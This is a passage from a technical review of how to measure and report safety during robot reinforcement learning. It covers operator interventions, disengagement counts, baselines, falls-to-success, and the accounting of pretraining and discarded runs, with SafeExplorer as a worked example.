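Work on real robots nevertheless supports the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues argue that the main burden on operators comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress. They did not sort takeovers by reason, so this is an informed judgement. Their view fits the list by Liu et al. and suggests that the intervention rate in manipulation studies mostly measures how much help the robot needs with its task.

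The operator's instructions also affect the intervention rate. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* has the operator fully control the robot for the first three to five episodes. In a run of 50 equally long episodes, five such episodes would put 10% of steps under human control even if the robot never needed help again. After five failures in a row, the operator also has to demonstrate the whole task.

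Under the protocol, operators sometimes leave a badly straying robot to explore, which lowers the intervention rate just when the policy is performing worst. This need not be dangerous, because the robot stays within set boundaries, but a low rate can accompany poor behaviour. The paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow the procedure strictly in practice, so readers also need to know how far operators departed from it.

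HIL-SERL's training procedure has a similar effect. Operators intervene often at first to demonstrate solutions, then gradually hold back as the policy improves, so a falling intervention curve is partly a result of the procedure.

The operator's skill also affects the count. In an experiment where the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps to finish an episode, and an unskilled one needed 125. A full takeover by the unskilled operator would therefore add 26% more human-controlled steps than one by the skilled operator, even though the robot needed the same help. In the Q-OIL study, about 30% of the participants' intervention segments left the simulated robot further from success.

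Learning methods that try to reduce interventions directly create a further problem. WHIRL learns to predict when the operator will take over and discourages the policy from entering states where that is likely. Yin and colleagues point out that the prediction mixes real risk with the operator's habits and attention. If an operator is nervous about the left side of the table, the robot may learn to avoid that side, and the intervention rate will fall without any change in the number of collisions the robot would have caused.

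### Events that a takeover prevents

When an operator's takeover prevents a collision, there is no collision to show that the takeover was necessary. Suppose a cautious operator and a relaxed one each supervise the same policy for an hour, and that the robot would have caused 20 collisions without them.

| | Cautious operator | Relaxed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers to prevent harm | 30 | 5 |
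| Collisions prevented | 18 | 5 |
| Collisions that occurred | 2 | 15 |

The same policy would look much safer under the cautious operator if a paper reported only collisions, and safer under the relaxed operator if it reported only takeovers, so readers need both numbers.

Together, the two numbers also give a rough range for what the policy would have done alone. If E is the number of events that occurred under the policy's control, P is the number of takeovers to prevent harm, and each takeover prevented at most one event, then the number without supervision, U, satisfies

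E ≤ U ≤ E + P.

The range is 2 to 32 collisions for the cautious operator and 15 to 20 for the relaxed one. Careful supervision protects the robot but leaves more uncertainty about the policy. Both ranges are approximate, because a takeover changes everything that follows. For example, without the takeover, a collision might have ended the episode and prevented later collisions. Takeovers meant to help with the task can also prevent collisions by accident.

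Better records can narrow the range. Ai and colleagues store the policy's proposed action at every step, including when a person is in control, and label the 15 frames before each takeover. A reviewer could use these records to judge whether the robot was about to hit something. The proposals are most useful in the first moments of a takeover, before the operator has moved the robot somewhere the policy would not have taken it.

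The log should also include a reason for each takeover. Operators can choose one immediately afterwards from a short list, such as "about to collide", "no progress" and "planned demonstration", with "unclear" as an option. In the UniIntervene++ experiments, operators used the same 3D mouse for corrections and safety overrides, so the two cannot be told apart by input device alone.

Intervention counts are easier to interpret when the operator follows a written rule for stepping in. Yin and colleagues allowed their operator to take over in only two situations. The first was when the robot was about to leave its permitted workspace. The second was when the robot was about to drop the object, according to the main text, or when it had already dropped the object or visibly lost its grip, according to the appendix. An operator following the main text would step in earlier and prevent some of the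 drops that the appendix's version allows.

The rule for when the operator takes over must also leave enough time to react. If an arm moves at 25 centimetres per second and the operator needs 0.4 seconds to respond, the arm travels another 10 centimetres. If the rule is to take over when the gripper is 5 centimetres from a camera, the operator would react too late. Measuring the operator's reaction time before training can show whether the rule is realistic.

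Yin and colleagues used the same operator for every method and acknowledge that this person knew which one was running. An operator who expects the new method to work may wait slightly longer before taking over. A study can reduce this risk by having software choose the method for each session without telling the operator, if the controls are the same for every method.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

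California has tried a similar count on a much larger scale. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving system failed and switched off, or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The definition left out takeovers for convenience, but companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety.

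News outlets often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,000 or so. Baidu's figure was based on six disengagements in roughly 108,000 miles, and Waymo's on 110 in about 1.45 million. The ranking did not adjust for the roads the cars used or how cautious their drivers were.

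Companies with good results also criticised the measure. In *The Disengagement Myth* (2020), Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that disengagements do not show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo also said that the count offered little insight into its system. Both companies had an interest in how the public judged them, but the objection is valid because a company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Having drivers wait longer could also make testing more dangerous.

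In April 2025, the department proposed moving away from disengagement counts towards reports of more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles getting stuck in traffic. Hard braking has a measurable threshold, so counting it depends less on whether a driver or company judged a takeover necessary.

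## Choosing baselines and comparing at equal performance

A claim that a method makes training safer needs a baseline. If a robot falls 12 times while learning to walk with a recovery policy, the count alone does not show whether it would have fallen 200 times without the policy or only five. The comparison should also account for how much each robot learned, because a robot that never attempts the task rarely has an accident.

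### Five baselines and what they answer

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| The same learner without the safety mechanism | How many events did the mechanism prevent? |
| The same learner with a tuned fixed penalty | Would a simpler method have done as well? |
| The starting policy, left unchanged | Was the training worth its risk? |
| The recovery policy alone | How good is the controller that the robot depends on? |
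| The same learner with simple action limits | Would slower or smoother movements have been enough? |

Training the same learner without its safety mechanism gives the most direct evidence of the mechanism's effect, as long as the reward, surface, starting posture and amount of training stay the same. For example, the hardware study *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares three ways of training the four-legged robot ANYmal-D that differ only in what the training prioritises. Each method has three seeds, matched across methods, and each final policy crossed a set of open steps 100 times.

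In a separate stair-climbing test, the robot scuffed its feet 14 times with the baseline and 7 times with the new method. It completed 49 of 50 trips up and down with the baseline and all 50 with the new method, so it did not avoid scuffs by climbing less. The study tested only final policies, but comparing methods at similar task performance would also work for falls during training.

A fixed penalty needs tuning before it makes a fair baseline, because a high penalty can discourage exploration (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, 2018). Yang and colleagues found that choosing the penalty took considerable effort in simulation.

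The unchanged starting policy is a useful baseline when the robot can already do the task to some extent. Wendl and colleagues compared their race car with the cautious policy it started from. In the two-leg balance task of Yang and colleagues, the policy from simulation kept the robot balanced for two jumps, and the policy after hardware training did so for up to four. The robot fell fewer than five times during that training, so readers can judge whether the improvement was worth the falls.

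Testing the recovery policy alone can reveal a problem before training begins. *SafeExplorer*, whose algorithm combines a learner with a recovery policy, includes such a test for a simulated two-legged walker. The test started each of three recovery policies in 200 states from which an unassisted walker nearly always fell within 20 steps. The policies saved the walker in 97%, 72% and 58% of these states.

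During training, the walker fell about 38,000 times with no recovery policy and 9,600 times with the best one. With each of the other two recovery policies, it fell more than 115,000 times and learned almost nothing. A recovery policy that failed in a quarter of dangerous states tripled the number of falls compared with having none. Without that baseline, a team could have mistaken the policy for a safety improvement.

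Many hardware studies, including the 2018 Minitaur study, already use simple action limits as precautions, such as a cap on joint speed or a filter that smooths the commands. Every condition should have these limits, because if only the new method has them, the comparison mixes their effect with that of the method. A baseline with no other safety measure then shows how much the limits achieve by themselves.

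### When the unprotected robot would break

Hardware studies often leave out the unprotected learner because running it could wreck the robot, whether that robot is legged or an arm. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) notes that an arm can break fragile objects, knock items out of reach or damage itself in a collision while exploring, and that these failures often require a person to step in. A team that leaves out this baseline has four substitutes, though none fully replaces it.

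In a matched simulation, the team compares the protected and unprotected learners on a model of the robot, using the same safety mechanism and definition of a fall as on the real one. The team can check the model by also running the protected learner on the real robot. If it falls 40 times in simulation and 43 times on hardware, the simulated count for the unprotected learner becomes more believable. This check is incomplete because an unprotected robot enters states that a protected one never reaches, and the model may be inaccurate in those states.

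A short hardware run that stops at a preset number of events avoids this uncertainty. For example, a team might plan to stop the unprotected robot at its tenth fall, which happens after eight minutes of robot time. If the protected robot fell twice in its first eight minutes, the team can compare ten measured falls with two over that period. It cannot extrapolate to 75 falls per hour, because the unprotected robot might soon have learned to stay upright.

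If Yang and colleagues had reported how many attempts each omitted baseline completed before its first fall, readers would have had a small hardware comparison that required one fall per method.

Padding or a tether can make longer runs without the safety method practical. Ha and colleagues fitted their Minitaur with a safety box, and Hu and colleagues held their humanoid up with ropes. Runs with and without the safety method need the same protection, because padding adds weight and ropes help the robot balance. The results then apply to a padded or tethered robot, which may fall more or less often than a bare one. The definition of a fall should also use tilt or height, since the protection removes most of the impact.

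Using numbers from an earlier paper requires no new experiments but gives the weakest evidence. The experiments may differ in robot weight, floor, cables, reward and definition of a fall, and any of these could explain a difference in the counts. Earlier numbers can help a team plan how many falls to expect, but they cannot support a claim that a new method halved the number of falls. If the robot can withstand ten falls, a stopped run combined with matched simulation is a much better choice.

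### Robots that hardly move

Even a perfectly matched baseline can be misleading if only one robot learns the task, because a safety mechanism can appear successful by preventing the robot from learning.

In one *SafeExplorer* test, a recovery policy takes over when a simulated four-legged robot called Ant leaves a region around its normal upright posture. This region usually grows during training. When it stayed at a quarter of its maximum size, Ant fell 4 times on average, compared with 866 under the usual schedule, but its reward was 990 instead of 2,698. Ant earns one point for every step it stays healthy, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 990 points is roughly what it would earn by standing still.

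Less extreme versions are harder to notice. In the simulated catwalk task of Yang and colleagues, a stricter rule for calling the recovery policy reduced the average number of falls from 335 to 275, but it also reduced the reward by more than half, from 1,575 to 677. A paper that reported only the falls could present this as an 18% improvement in safety.

Dividing incidents by robot time does not make the comparison fair, because a motionless robot can accumulate hours without an incident. Reporting reward alongside falls exposes this problem but often leaves no clear winner. If one method has 40 falls and a reward of 900 and another has 25 falls and a reward of 700, readers cannot tell which would have had fewer falls by the time it reached the same reward.

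### Falls-to-success, step by step

Falls-to-success answers that question by counting the training falls before a run first reaches and holds a stated level of performance. If N(t) is the number of falls up to time t, m(t) is the robot's recent average performance, θ is the threshold and w is the period for which the robot must hold it, then

t* = the first t for which m(s) ≥ θ at every s from t to t + w

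falls-to-success = N(t*).

The table shows an invented 80-minute run, divided into ten-minute blocks. The team requires the robot to stay at or above the threshold for three blocks in a row.

| Block | Metres walked per minute | Falls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 | 7 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 | 34 |
| 6 | 13 | 36 |
| 7 | 12 | 37 |
| 8 | 14 | 39 |

The robot first passes a threshold of 10 metres per minute in block 3, drops below it in block 4, and stays above it from block 5 onwards, so its falls-to-success is 34. Without the persistence rule, the figure would be 22, because the temporary improvement in block 3 would count as success.

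A threshold of 6 metres per minute gives 22 falls, because the robot stays above 6 from block 3 onwards. With a threshold of 14, the robot reaches the required speed only in the last block, so nobody knows whether it would have held it. The run is therefore censored, and the team knows only that meeting this threshold would have taken at least 39 falls.

The result depends heavily on the performance threshold, so a study should use several and plot falls-to-success against them. The plot shows whether one method is better at every threshold or only at easy ones.

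### What to do with runs that never succeed

Leaving out the failed runs would favour a method that succeeds rarely but quickly. Assigning each failed run its total falls over the full training budget has a worse effect, as shown by the following example of three methods with five runs each.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls before success | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | none succeeded | 10, 12 |
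| Total falls in failed runs | no failed runs | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 80, 90, 100 |
| Solve count | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average of successful runs | 40 | none | 11 |
| Average with full-budget counts for failed runs | 40 | 2 | 58.4 |

Method B produces a robot that stands still. If a failed run is scored by its number of falls over the full training budget, method B scores 2 and ranks as the safest of the three. *SafeExplorer* treats failed runs as censored for this reason. The calculation can stay the same, but the result becomes a lower bound. Method B needs at least 2 falls on average to reach success, and possibly infinitely many. Reporting this bound with the solve count of 0 of 5 makes it clear that the low score is not evidence of safety.

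The lower bound also shows that method C needed more falls than method A, averaging at least 58.4 across all five runs. Method C looks best only when the average is limited to its two successful runs, which averaged 11 falls.

Another useful figure is falls per success, the total number of falls in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. It estimates how many falls a laboratory should expect if it restarts after each failed run until one succeeds. It is 200/5 = 40 for method A and 292/2 = 146 for method C. It is undefined for method B because the robot never learned to walk.

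### SafeExplorer as a full example

*SafeExplorer* (July 2026) applies this measure to three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that can move only in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs and eight joints; and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. Each method has ten seeds per robot. The training would take about 111 hours of robot time each for HalfCheetah and Ant, and 44 hours for Go1, so a laboratory could not simply repeat these experiments on hardware.

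The SafeExplorer algorithm modifies PPO so that it does not treat the recovery policy's actions as the learner's choices. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only where the recovery succeeded.

The comparison includes plain PPO and adapted versions of two earlier methods, Recovery RL and the method of Yang and colleagues. The adapted versions use SafeExplorer's recovery policy and its rule for when to call it, so the three methods differ only in how they learn from the steps that policy controls. This isolates SafeExplorer's new idea well. However, the adaptations leave out Recovery RL's learned prediction of danger and the model that Yang and colleagues used to decide when to return control, so the results do not show how the original methods would have performed.

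The last two baselines, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, are constrained solvers that have no recovery policy and try to keep falls within a set limit. The table gives the average number of falls over the whole of training, along with the final reward for Ant. It excludes falls during the earlier training of the recovery policies.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Go1 | Falls, Ant | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
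| PPO | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| Yang and colleagues, adapted | 1,135 | 5,410 | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. On Ant, both adapted methods fell more often than unprotected PPO. The recovery policy for this robot was unreliable, and both methods kept returning to states from which it could not prevent a fall.

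Some of the fall counts look different when reward is taken into account. PPO-Lagrangian fell least on HalfCheetah, but its reward was 2,743, compared with 3,855 for SafeExplorer. CPO and SafeExplorer fell about equally often on Ant, but SafeExplorer earned 2.3 times CPO's reward. On Go1, SafeExplorer had both the fewest falls and the highest reward, 5,509.

The main reward thresholds for falls-to-success were 4,800 on HalfCheetah, 2,250 on Ant and 4,500 on Go1. SafeExplorer reached the Ant threshold in all ten runs, after about 24 falls, while no baseline in the table reached it in any run. It also reached the Go1 threshold in all ten runs, after about 154 falls, and the baselines' lower bounds on falls were 10 to 246 times higher. On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer succeeded in only three of ten runs, compared with five for the adapted Yang method.

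The persistence rule made a large difference for PPO on Go1, which reached the threshold at least briefly in all ten runs but held it in only five. Without the rule, SafeExplorer's figure on Go1 would have been 120 falls instead of 154.

### Solvers that exceeded their own limits

The two constrained solvers, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, or one fall in 20 episodes. Both met it on HalfCheetah. By the end of training on Ant, CPO was at 0.10 and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.33. On Go1, PPO-Lagrangian was at 0.38 and CPO at 0.96, so CPO's robot fell in about 19 episodes out of 20. It fell more often than the robot trained with plain PPO and earned about a tenth as much reward.

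A paper should report the constraint cost that a constrained baseline reached alongside the limit it was given. A "constrained" method is designed to satisfy its constraint, but the robot may still violate it in almost every episode.

*SafeExplorer* argues that poor tuning does not explain these failures. The solvers did benefit from rescaled observations and rewards, which SafeExplorer did not use. But apart from the constraint settings, they ran largely with the OmniSafe library's defaults, and the paper's tuning experiment did not include them. The evidence therefore shows only that the solvers failed at these settings.

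In a second experiment, the solvers instead had to limit steps outside the safe region to 5 per episode. On Ant, both solvers satisfied this limit, yet CPO's robot fell at least 11,000 times and PPO-Lagrangian's at least 8,000 times. A robot can fall often while spending little time outside the region, so meeting the limit did not prevent falls.

### Tuning and the trigger radius

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it. To see how much this mattered, *SafeExplorer* tried three settings for each of the adapted methods. The table compares the default with a better setting. Its results come from new runs, so those for the default differ somewhat from the ones above.

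| Robot and adapted method | Default: falls, reward | Better setting: falls, reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Recovery RL | 2,852, 1,500 | 1,557, 3,544 |
| HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues | 943, 3,415 | 738, 4,427 |
| Go1, Recovery RL | 2,132, 2,895 | 1,566, 3,088 |
| Go1, Yang and colleagues | 4,573, 1,977 | 2,314, 2,513 |

Tuning halved the falls of the adapted Yang method on Go1 and more than doubled the reward of Recovery RL on HalfCheetah. One tuned baseline earned more reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, but with about 48 times as many falls. Neither method worked on Ant at any setting. SafeExplorer kept its advantage after the tuning, but a smaller advantage might have disappeared. On hardware, where testing each extra setting causes more falls, a team can at least give every method the same number of trial runs and report that number.

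The size of the safe region affects the comparison even more. *SafeExplorer* calls the region's maximum size the radius. With a larger radius, the robot can stray further from its normal posture before the recovery policy takes over.

| Robot | Main radius | Reduction in falls | Wider radius | Reduction in falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 255 times | 3.2 | about 34 times |
| Ant | 0.4 | 43 times | 0.56 | about 32 times |
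| Go1 | 0.15 | 21 times | 2.2 | 1.6 times |

At the wide Go1 radius, the recovery policy almost never takes over, so the algorithm behaves nearly like plain PPO and a small reduction in falls is expected. This radius is also about 15 times the main one, a much bigger change than for the other two robots. Still, the result shows that the "21 times fewer falls" figure depends on the radius. The researchers chose the main radii by checking that the recovery policy intervened less as training went on, without a systematic search. Anyone who uses the method on another robot would have to choose a new radius and could get a very different reduction.

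### Objections to falls-to-success

Critics can object that the threshold is arbitrary and that researchers may pick one that suits their method. The SafeExplorer team set the Ant and Go1 thresholds themselves. They took the HalfCheetah threshold from a standard version of the task in which episodes never end early, so the threshold is harder to reach in their version. They kept it even though it made their solve count look poor, because changing a threshold after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

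Their main reply is to report seven thresholds for each robot, and the extra thresholds reveal a weakness. At the lowest HalfCheetah threshold, a reward of 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine after about eight. PPO-Lagrangian is therefore the safer choice for someone who needs only modest performance from this robot. On Ant and Go1, no baseline had both a higher solve rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer at any threshold.

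A team can make the performance threshold less arbitrary by deriving it from the robot's task. If a delivery robot has to walk at half a metre per second, that speed is a better threshold than a round number of reward points, and the team can write it down before training.

Another objection is that falls-to-success compares only the runs that reached the threshold, and those runs may be unusual. On HalfCheetah, for example, the SafeExplorer robots that learned to run fast evidently fell more than those that did not. The three successful runs fell between 11 and 47 times before reaching the threshold, while all ten runs averaged only 15 falls over the whole of training.

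When some runs fail to solve the task, papers usually report solve counts and lower bounds, but falls per success can sometimes show which method is safer. SafeExplorer's ten runs on HalfCheetah had about 153 falls and three successes in total, so the method needed at most about 51 falls per success, even counting the falls in failed runs. The adapted Yang method needed at least 80 falls in each of its successful runs. SafeExplorer therefore had fewer falls per success, although its estimate is based on only three successes.

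Falls-to-success also excludes falls after the robot reaches the threshold. SafeExplorer's Go1 fell about 154 times before reaching it and 830 times over the whole of training, so most of its falls came later. A laboratory would avoid those later falls only if it stopped training at the threshold, so studies should report both falls-to-success and total falls.

Finally, a study has to state whether the recovery policy was available when it measured performance. SafeExplorer's thresholds use the reward earned with the recovery policy available. At the end of training on Go1, the reward averaged 5,384 with the recovery policy and 4,800 without it, so the robot passed the main threshold either way. The two-legged walker from the earlier test earned 636 with the best recovery policy and 260 without it. The walker's falls-to-success would describe the learner and the recovery policy together,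 which is appropriate only if the robot will keep using both.

### The safe goal count

Some tasks have a clear goal in each episode, such as inserting a plug or reaching a charging station. For these, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose a simpler way to combine performance and safety. Their safe goal count is the number of training episodes in which the robot reaches the goal and keeps every cost within its limit:

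safe goal count = Σ 1(goal reached and C_j ≤ b_j for every j).

The sum covers all training episodes. C_j is the episode's cost for constraint j, b_j is the limit, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. The safe goal rate is the share of recent episodes that meet this condition. A robot scores zero on both measures if it never moves or if it reaches every goal by driving through obstacles.

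Girstl and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze with one, two or three rooms, where each step in a forbidden area counted as 1 towards a limit of 5. In the two-room maze, only their own algorithm reached a safe goal rate above 60%. Some of the others learned to avoid the forbidden areas so strongly that they got stuck in corners, which could have looked like good behaviour if only violations had been counted. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned their own algorithm but ran most of the others with default settings, so the results may overstate its advantage.

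The safe goal count needs no performance threshold and handles failed runs without censoring, since a run that never succeeds scores zero. An episode that exceeds the limit by 1 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 500, which keeps the measure stable by limiting the influence of a few extreme episodes but hides severity. The measure also gives the same score to two robots that each succeed safely in 100 of 1,000 episodes, even if one times out in the remaining 900 and the other crashes. A study that uses the safe goal count therefore has to list the unsafe episodes separately.

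## Counting failures outside the reported run

Most papers count safety events only during the reported training run, though the robot may already have fallen many times in earlier experiments. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) instead counts hardware failures over a whole project. It introduces a three-fingered robot hand and a four-legged walker, and gives approximate figures for twelve months of use at two sites. At one site, 19 motors broke in 9,000 hours of training, and at the other, 10 broke in 5,000 hours, which is about two per 1,000 hours at each site.

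These figures include the robots' development period. Ahn and colleagues say the finished robots were much more reliable but don't give separate figures for them, so readers can't tell how many motors broke during the published experiments. The combined figures are still useful to a laboratory planning a similar project, because it will also have to pay for motors that break during development.

### Failures before and beside the run

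| Stage | Example | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training the recovery policy | falls while the recovery policies in *SafeExplorer* learned to stand | simulation |
| Collecting prior data | Wendl and colleagues driving their race car to record data | hardware |
| Tuning | falls under the settings that the SafeExplorer team tried for other methods | simulation |
| Pilot runs | 169 early attempts by Joy | simulation |
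| Abandoned runs | the two experiments that stopped because of back pain | hardware |
| Repairs | the motors that Ahn and colleagues replaced | hardware |

Adding simulated and hardware failures together gives a misleading total. If a robot falls 5,000 times in simulation and 12 times in the laboratory, the total is 5,012. Doubling the laboratory falls would raise it only to 5,024, even though only those falls can damage the robot. A study should therefore list the two counts separately and explain any calculation that combines them.

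### The end-to-end reduction

SafeExplorer's 43-fold reduction on the simulated Ant robot, from 37,600 falls per run with plain PPO to 866, leaves out 17,723 falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning. An appendix to *SafeExplorer* includes these falls in the comparison, and the same calculation works for any method with a pretrained part:

end-to-end reduction = B / (M + P/n).

B is the number of falls per run with the baseline, M is the number per run with the new method, P is the number during pretraining, and n is the number of runs that reuse the pretrained part. For a single run on Ant, the result is

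37,600 / (866 + 17,723) ≈ 2.0.

If 40 runs share the recovery policy, each is charged with about 443 pretraining falls:

37,600 / (866 + 443) ≈ 29.

The table shows the results for all three robots. The paper gives every figure except those for ten runs, which follow from the formula.

| Robot | Pretraining falls | Reduction without pretraining | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
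| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255 times | 21 times | 121 times | 200 times |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times | 14 times | 29 times |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times | 13 times | 18 times |

The abstract gives only the reductions that exclude pretraining, and states that they assume a recovery controller is already available. This assumption matters most for Ant, where a laboratory without one would avoid only about half of the falls in its first run.

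The paper uses 40 because it counts 40 runs in its study that used the recovery policy. The main comparison has only ten SafeExplorer runs per robot, so the others presumably tested comparison methods or variants. Researchers may well need that many runs, but a company that wants one walking robot may need only one or two. A robot of a different design would probably need a new recovery policy.

The result also depends on when the pretraining count stops. The Ant team used a version of the recovery policy saved after 2 million steps, but training continued to 3 million steps and added 3,702 falls. Including these falls lowers the single-run reduction from 2.0 to 1.7. A team that can choose the best version only after pretraining ends should count every fall up to that point.

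Pretraining falls also need to be counted under the same definition as falls in the main run. HalfCheetah's 168 pretraining falls are episodes that an older version of the training program ended early, under a rule the team no longer has. If the current definition gave twice as many, the single-run reduction would be 11-fold instead of 21-fold.

If the baseline also has a pretrained part, its pretraining falls belong in the numerator. On Go1, the adapted version of Recovery RL used the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer and fell 1,753 times per run, while SafeExplorer fell 830 times. This is a 2.1-fold reduction, but adding 5,469 pretraining falls to each method gives 7,222 and 6,299, a reduction of only 13%.

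### How much of the pretraining to charge

The main argument for counting all pretraining falls is that the method could not have worked without them. Leaving them out would also let a team improve its reported results by relabelling part of the training. If a robot falls 90 times in its first hour and 10 times in its second, calling the first hour "pretraining" would cut the reported falls from 100 to 10.

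Dividing the falls among several runs is reasonable when those runs reuse the recovery policy. In that case, n should be the number of runs completed so far, since expected runs may never happen.

How pretraining falls should be counted depends on where a laboratory would train the recovery policy, because the comparison is meant to indicate what would happen on a real robot. The argument for leaving them out is that they do little harm if they happen in simulation or in a protective rig. *SafeExplorer* describes them as moved to a phase in which failures are controlled and do little damage. This is a good reason to leave simulated pretraining out of a hardware count. But *SafeExplorer*'s main runs were simulated too, so being simulated is not a reason to count the falls in those runs and exclude the ones in pretraining.

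Training Ant's recovery policy on hardware would require many resets. Each practice episode began with random joint positions and a randomly tilted body, so that the policy would learn to recover from bad postures. The 2 million steps correspond to about 28 hours of robot time, during which the robot fell roughly 640 times an hour, almost twice as often as with plain PPO. If a rig needed 30 seconds to move the robot into each new starting posture, just the resets after falls would take about 148 hours.

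A rig can also make a fall much less severe, so falls should be reported by severity class to distinguish a pretraining fall caught by a rope from a later fall onto concrete. For hardware pretraining, the safest choice is to lead with the single-run figure and also publish B, M and P, so that readers can calculate the reduction for their own number of runs. For simulated pretraining, the hardware comparison can leave out simulated falls if they are reported next to it.

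### Tuning and rejected recovery policies

SafeExplorer's end-to-end figures include the pretraining of the recovery policy but not the falls during tuning, which can be far more numerous. On Go1, tuning the two adapted comparison methods took 59 runs. Multiplying each setting's average falls per run by its number of runs gives about 168,000 falls, 20 times as many as in SafeExplorer's ten main runs combined.

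These falls did no damage because they happened in simulation, and the tuning made the comparison fairer. A team using real robots would have to weigh that fairness against the damage from falls. It should report tuning falls separately for each method, because a new method that needed 50 trial runs may be less safe to adopt than one that worked at its first setting.

Failures from training recovery policies that a team later rejects also belong in the count. The best recovery policy for the simulated two-legged walker reduced falls 3.9-fold, or 3.6-fold when its 1,027 pretraining falls are included. Another recovery policy, which the best setup did not use, had 586 pretraining falls, and including those as well lowers the reduction to 3.4-fold.

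Testing a recovery policy before training also causes falls, but far fewer than training with a poor one. Testing the walker's three candidates caused about 146 failures in total. The same test would be hard to run on hardware, because you can't easily put a real robot back into the middle of a stumble.

### Safety while collecting prior data

Some methods deliberately collect unsafe data before training so that the program can learn to recognise danger. Recovery RL (2020), for example, pretrains its danger predictor and recovery policy on examples of constraint violations. The paper acknowledges that collecting these examples requires breaking the constraints, but says that hand-designed policies or human supervision can keep the process under control. The robot then needs fewer uncontrolled violations during training.

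The amount of unsafe data varies widely. *SRL-VIC* (2024), a study of robot tasks that involve contact, used 40,018 simulated transitions, each a record of one time step. Only 185 of them contained a violation, although the team had chosen random states and actions that were likely to cause one. Publishing both numbers lets readers estimate how many violations might occur when collecting similar data on hardware.

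*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) used 2 million simulated transitions, half of them from random actions, and kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. If the 2 million were counted after this selection, they contain at least 20,000 violations. The selection is sensible for teaching a program about danger, but it removes most of the safe operation, so a violation rate calculated from the selected data would greatly overestimate how often the robot was unsafe.

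Researchers can also collect data on the real robot. In a second experiment with their race car, Wendl and colleagues recorded 25,000 real transitions while the car followed the cautious policy from the simulator. They used the data to train a new starting policy without further driving, then continued training it on the track with five seeds. They describe the data as roughly ten minutes of driving, though 25,000 steps at 60 per second would take only about seven.

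The paper plots the car's cost during the later learning, but its description of the data collection gives neither the cost nor the number of collisions. The policy was designed to be cautious, so the car probably drove fairly safely, but it could still have collided with something.

The total cost should be easy to recover. A step's cost rises with the car's speed as it enters the area around a tyre, and each step outside the arena adds 1. The team also needed costs to train the new starting policy under a constraint. If the collection included five collisions, for example, the end-to-end formula would add one collision to each of the five later runs.

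Failures during demonstrations need to be counted too. A person steering a robot arm can hit the table with it, then delete the recording and try again. The finished data set would contain only good demonstrations, so a safety count based on it would miss the collision.

### Pilot runs and discarded runs

Teams often have good reasons to leave early attempts out of their main results, but readers can judge those reasons only if the paper gives them. Joy tested language models as planners for a simulated robot arm and accounted for all 169 pilot attempts. Ninety-nine used an online model and stopped before the simulation began: 70 because of connection or other runtime errors, 26 because the account had exceeded its quota, and three before taking a step. The other 70 attempts used a model on a local computer and ran without a software crash, and 20 completed the task.

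Joy kept all 169 of these, 99 failed attempts and 70 completed episodes, separate from the 150 episodes of the main evaluation. Leaving the failed attempts out of a safety rate is clearly justified because the arm never moved, so they add neither events nor exposure. For the completed episodes, the audit gives the number of successes but not the number of safety incidents.

Discarding a run is much harder to justify when the robot's behaviour ended it. Suppose a team plans five one-hour runs for each of two methods, and two of the runs with method X end after 15 minutes because a leg breaks.

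| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in completed runs | 8, 10, 12 | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 |
| Falls in runs that ended in breakage | 15, 20 | no such runs |
| Falls per hour, completed runs only | 10 | 15 |
| Falls per hour, all runs | 18.6 | 15 |
| Average falls per run, all runs | 13 | 15 |

Method X appears a third safer than method Y when the broken runs are left out, but its fall rate is 24% higher when they are included. A robot that falls often is more likely to break, so discarding broken runs tends to remove the worst ones. Repeating them with new seeds until five runs are complete would cause the same problem.

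Even if the team keeps every run, Method X still looks better on average falls per run, because the broken robots had only 15 minutes in which to fall. The team should report the rate of falls over all robot time, together with the number of breakages.

The bias can also make the benefit of a new method look smaller. If the unprotected baseline breaks the robot and the team drops those runs, the baseline looks safer than it was.

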